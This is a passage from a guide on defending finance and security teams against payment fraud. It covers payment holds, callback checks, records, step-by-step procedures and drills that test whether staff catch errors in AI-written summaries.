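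The hold should last until someone confirms the request. If it expired after 30 days, the payment would go out on day 31 even if nobody had called. Stampli, which sells invoice-processing software, recommends automatically blocking payments to a supplier with a pending bank change until the change is verified and approved, so that a scheduled payment run can't send money before the check is finished. Stampli has a commercial interest in automation, but the reasoning is sound.

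A short wait after the confirmation would give an honest supplier time to object before the first payment. Resourceful Finance Pro recommends notifying the supplier that its record has changed and asking it to call if it didn't request this. The notice should go to the old contact details as well as the new ones, because otherwise it might reach only the criminal. The wait could last a few days from the notice, though the exact number is a matter of judgement.

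Holding a payment can hurt a supplier that needs the money. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Mandate Fraud Supplier Guide* deals with this by telling suppliers in advance that the hospitals may not pay invoices until they have fully verified any changes, and asking suppliers to respond promptly. Employees then have less to explain when they call a supplier that has read the guide.

### What happens if nobody answers

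Unanswered confirmation calls are a common problem. *Fraudulent Emails That Made It Into Your Inbox* (Richardson, 2025) lists suppliers who don't pick up, time zones, busy staff and missing contacts among the reasons these calls fail. If the procedure doesn't cover failed calls, an employee facing a deadline has to choose between paying late and skipping the check.

The Massachusetts Comptroller tells staff who can't personally verify a change to consult a supervisor. The supervisor can help find another known contact, perhaps in a signed contract or an earlier invoice, or take responsibility for paying late. But the advice is bad if staff treat her approval as confirmation, because she knows no more about the supplier's bank account than they do.

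The UW procedure lets staff waive the check for certain address changes when normal verification is unavailable and the supplier's invoices have totalled less than $7,500 a year for the current and previous two years. But past invoices don't limit the size of the next one, so a criminal could impersonate a small supplier and send a large bill. An exception for small sums makes sense, but it should depend on the payment about to go out.

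### Urgent requests and senior people

People tend to shorten checks when a request is urgent, and criminals exploit this. According to the NHS authority, criminals often send requests at busy times, such as the end of the financial year or the summer holidays, and press staff to act quickly. A better rule is to require an additional check when a request for money or access is urgent, so that the pressure makes the fraud harder to carry out. For example, a payment that normally needs one approver would need a second.

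This rule comes from experience with fraud, and its effect on losses is unknown. It also slows down honest people with real emergencies. The organisation can limit the delay by having a second approver on call, so the extra check takes a few minutes of someone's time and doesn't have to wait until the next day.

A warning about a compromised account needs different treatment, because an intruder may do more damage while everyone waits. The employee should immediately take a step that is safe whether or not the warning is true, such as opening the account from her own bookmark.

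Employees need courage to delay a payment requested by a chief executive. In *Best Practices for Sending Wire Transfers* (2023), the Washington State Auditor's Office tells staff to call the person who authorised a transfer, using a number already on file that they have used before. Its guidance on ACH payments asks managers to empower finance staff to be "responsibly suspicious", and the Bank of Oklahoma wants employees to feel able to say that they will call right back.

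Encouragement like this is easy to give, and a junior employee may reasonably doubt it. A promise would be more convincing if the chief executive put it in writing and it had practical consequences. The chief executive could promise that nobody may waive the check on a request they made themselves, that a late fee caused by a hold will never count against the employee, and that staff can report pressure to someone who doesn't work for the person applying it. These measures are customary or common sense, but an organisation can test them by sending a false request in an executive's name.

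### What to record

The UW System requires a record of how staff verified a change, who did it and when, whom they contacted, and whether the result was positive. It also requires staff to save an electronic copy of the original email, because a printout would lose the metadata (technical information such as the route the message took) that investigators need if the request is fraudulent. An organisation that uses AI summaries should save the summary too, because regenerating it may produce different text.

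These records are useful after a fraud, but they don't prove that anyone compared the details. A payment can be fraudulent even when its file is complete. In another Baltimore case, the city nearly lost a payment meant for a public works contractor, but the receiving bank noticed that the company's name didn't match the account holder's. An official told The Baltimore Banner that the employees had broken no city policies and that the person who requested the change had submitted all the proper documents.

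A better record contains something the checker could have learned only by checking. Instead of ticking "amount verified", the employee could type the amount from the original email into an empty field while the summary is hidden. The payment system would compare her figure with the one in the payment request. If she checks by phone, she could enter the four digits the supplier gives her, and only then would the screen show the digits in the request.

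People can get around this by copying the figure from somewhere else, and it doesn't work for omissions, because nobody can design a field for every line that might be missing. But it does make some inattentive checks show up as mismatches. J.P. Morgan advises companies to verify each step again when the bank flags a payment, rather than rely on their team's word. That is easier if the record contains the answers people received.

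### Three written procedures

The following procedures combine these elements. The numbers of attempts, days and months are examples, and each organisation would have to choose its own.

**When an AI summary reports a compromised account**

1. Do not use any phone number, link or QR code from the summary or the message.
2. Read the whole original message, including earlier messages in the thread, and note whether it contains the warning.
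3. Open the account from your own bookmark or by typing the address. Look at its security page and recent logins.
4. If you see a login you don't recognise, change the password there and call the help desk at the number in the staff directory. If you can't get into the account, call the help desk straight away.
5. If the help desk doesn't answer, call the security team's emergency number in the same directory. Never go back to the number in the warning.
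6. Send the security team the original message and a copy of the summary, even if the account is safe.

Steps 3 and 4 come before the report so that a real intruder doesn't gain time. The employee checks the account even if the message contains no warning, because the check takes only a minute and doesn't depend on her having read the email correctly.

**When a supplier's bank details change**

1. The payment system holds all payments to the supplier as soon as anyone requests the change.
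2. An employee who maintains the supplier file reads the original email and its attachments, then saves both.
3. She looks up when the supplier's phone number last changed. If that was within six months, she uses the earlier number.
4. She calls and asks for the person responsible for the supplier's bank details. She asks whether the account has changed, which bank it is with, and what the last four digits are, without reading anything out.
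5. If nobody answers, she tries again at two other times over two working days. A supervisor then looks for another contact in the organisation's own records. The hold stays in place.
6. A second employee, who cannot edit the supplier file, compares the recorded answers with the request and runs a payee-name check using the supplier's legal name.
7. The organisation notifies the supplier at its old and new contact details, waits three working days, and releases the payment.
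8. After the first payment, someone calls the supplier to confirm that the money arrived.

The last call can't prevent the first loss, but it may reveal the fraud while the bank can still freeze the money and before a second payment goes to the same account. If the request is urgent, a manager also has to approve the release in step 7.

**When an analyst is about to close an incident on an AI-written summary**

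1. Open the incident record and the underlying logs before reading the summary, or hide the summary if you have already seen it.
2. Write one sentence that explains why the incident can be closed, and list the log entries that support it.
3. Read the summary. Compare its account names, times, affected systems and conclusion with the logs, and look for later entries that correct earlier ones.
4. Check which systems the assistant searched and when. If it could not read a relevant system, or new entries have arrived since, search again.
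5. If the explanation depends on what a person did, such as logging in while travelling, call that person at a number from staff records.
6. If a log is missing or the person doesn't answer, leave the incident open and pass it to the next shift with a note of what is missing.
7. For the most serious incidents, a second analyst reads the logs and reaches a conclusion before seeing yours.

The main evidence for this last procedure comes from *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, the original report of the study of 18 analysts and 50 incidents mentioned earlier. The analysts worked at Google, and the incidents included exposed passwords, malware, phishing and break-ins to cloud systems. Researchers showed the analysts two summaries of the same incident side by side and asked which they preferred and why. The fully automatic summaries contained omissions and errors,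 which is a good reason to return to the logs, but the researchers did not test whether a procedure like this one would stop an analyst from closing a real incident.

Verification also uses up some of the time that the summary saved. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* complained that they spent a lot of time filling in report templates and writing summaries. An analyst could still save time by letting the assistant write the closing report, as long as she has already decided from the logs that the incident can be closed.

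### Testing the procedure

The NHS authority recommends that health organisations test their finance teams with fictitious requests, whether by email, phone or video call, such as a supplier asking to change its bank account or a senior employee asking for an urgent payment. These drills test whether staff recognise a fraudulent request, so an organisation that relies on AI summaries also needs drills in which the message is genuine and the summary is false.

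The testing team could send an employee an ordinary invoice and replace the assistant's summary with one the team has written. Some summaries would give a wrong amount, some would include an invented security alert, and some would leave out a condition. The false details should be as specific and plausible as the real ones, as they were in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, or staff will recognise the drill by its style. The team also has to block the resulting payments and tell the real supplier beforehand if anyone might call them.

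Correct summaries belong in the test too. Without them, an employee who rejected every summary would get a perfect score.

The example below uses invented results from six months of work and drills.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Required checks completed | Logged checks divided by all decisions that needed one | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Planted errors caught | Errors that staff noticed before acting, divided by errors planted | 14 of 20 (70%) |
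| False alarms | Correct drill summaries that staff rejected, divided by all correct drill summaries | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Time taken | Typical and slowest times from opening the source to deciding | 1 minute typical, 2 days slowest |
| Bypasses | Holds or approvals that someone deliberately overrode | 4 |

The second row shows that staff missed three in ten errors. A manager who saw only the first row would think the procedure was working almost perfectly. If the team finds that five of the six people who missed an error had logged a completed check, the problem is how people compare the texts, and a reminder to follow the procedure won't solve it.

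The total in the first row must not come from the log of checks, because a skipped check leaves no entry there. The Washington auditors suggest that managers compare the source documents with a system report that lists every change to supplier accounts since the last payment run. The same report can supply the number of checks that should have taken place. The count of bypasses should also come from the payment system's records, since people who override a hold have little reason to report it.

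Twenty planted errors give only a rough result. If staff caught 14 of them, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 per cent. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the range to about 60 to 79 per cent. Few departments can run 100 drills without staff noticing, so a small organisation should use its score to find weak points rather than as a precise measurement. It should still report wrong amounts, false alerts and omissions separately, because a good average could hide the fact that nobody catches omissions.

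Too many planted errors would also distort the test. Employees who see a false summary every few days will soon read more carefully than usual. That may be good training, since people check more after seeing an aid fail, but it makes the result a poor guide to how carefully they would read in an ordinary month.

Staff should know that drills happen, but not when, and each person should hear privately what they caught and missed. If managers punish mistakes, staff will have a reason to hide them, including mistakes with real payments. Some drills should fall just before a holiday or in the last week of the financial year, when criminals are likely to attack and staff have the least time to check.
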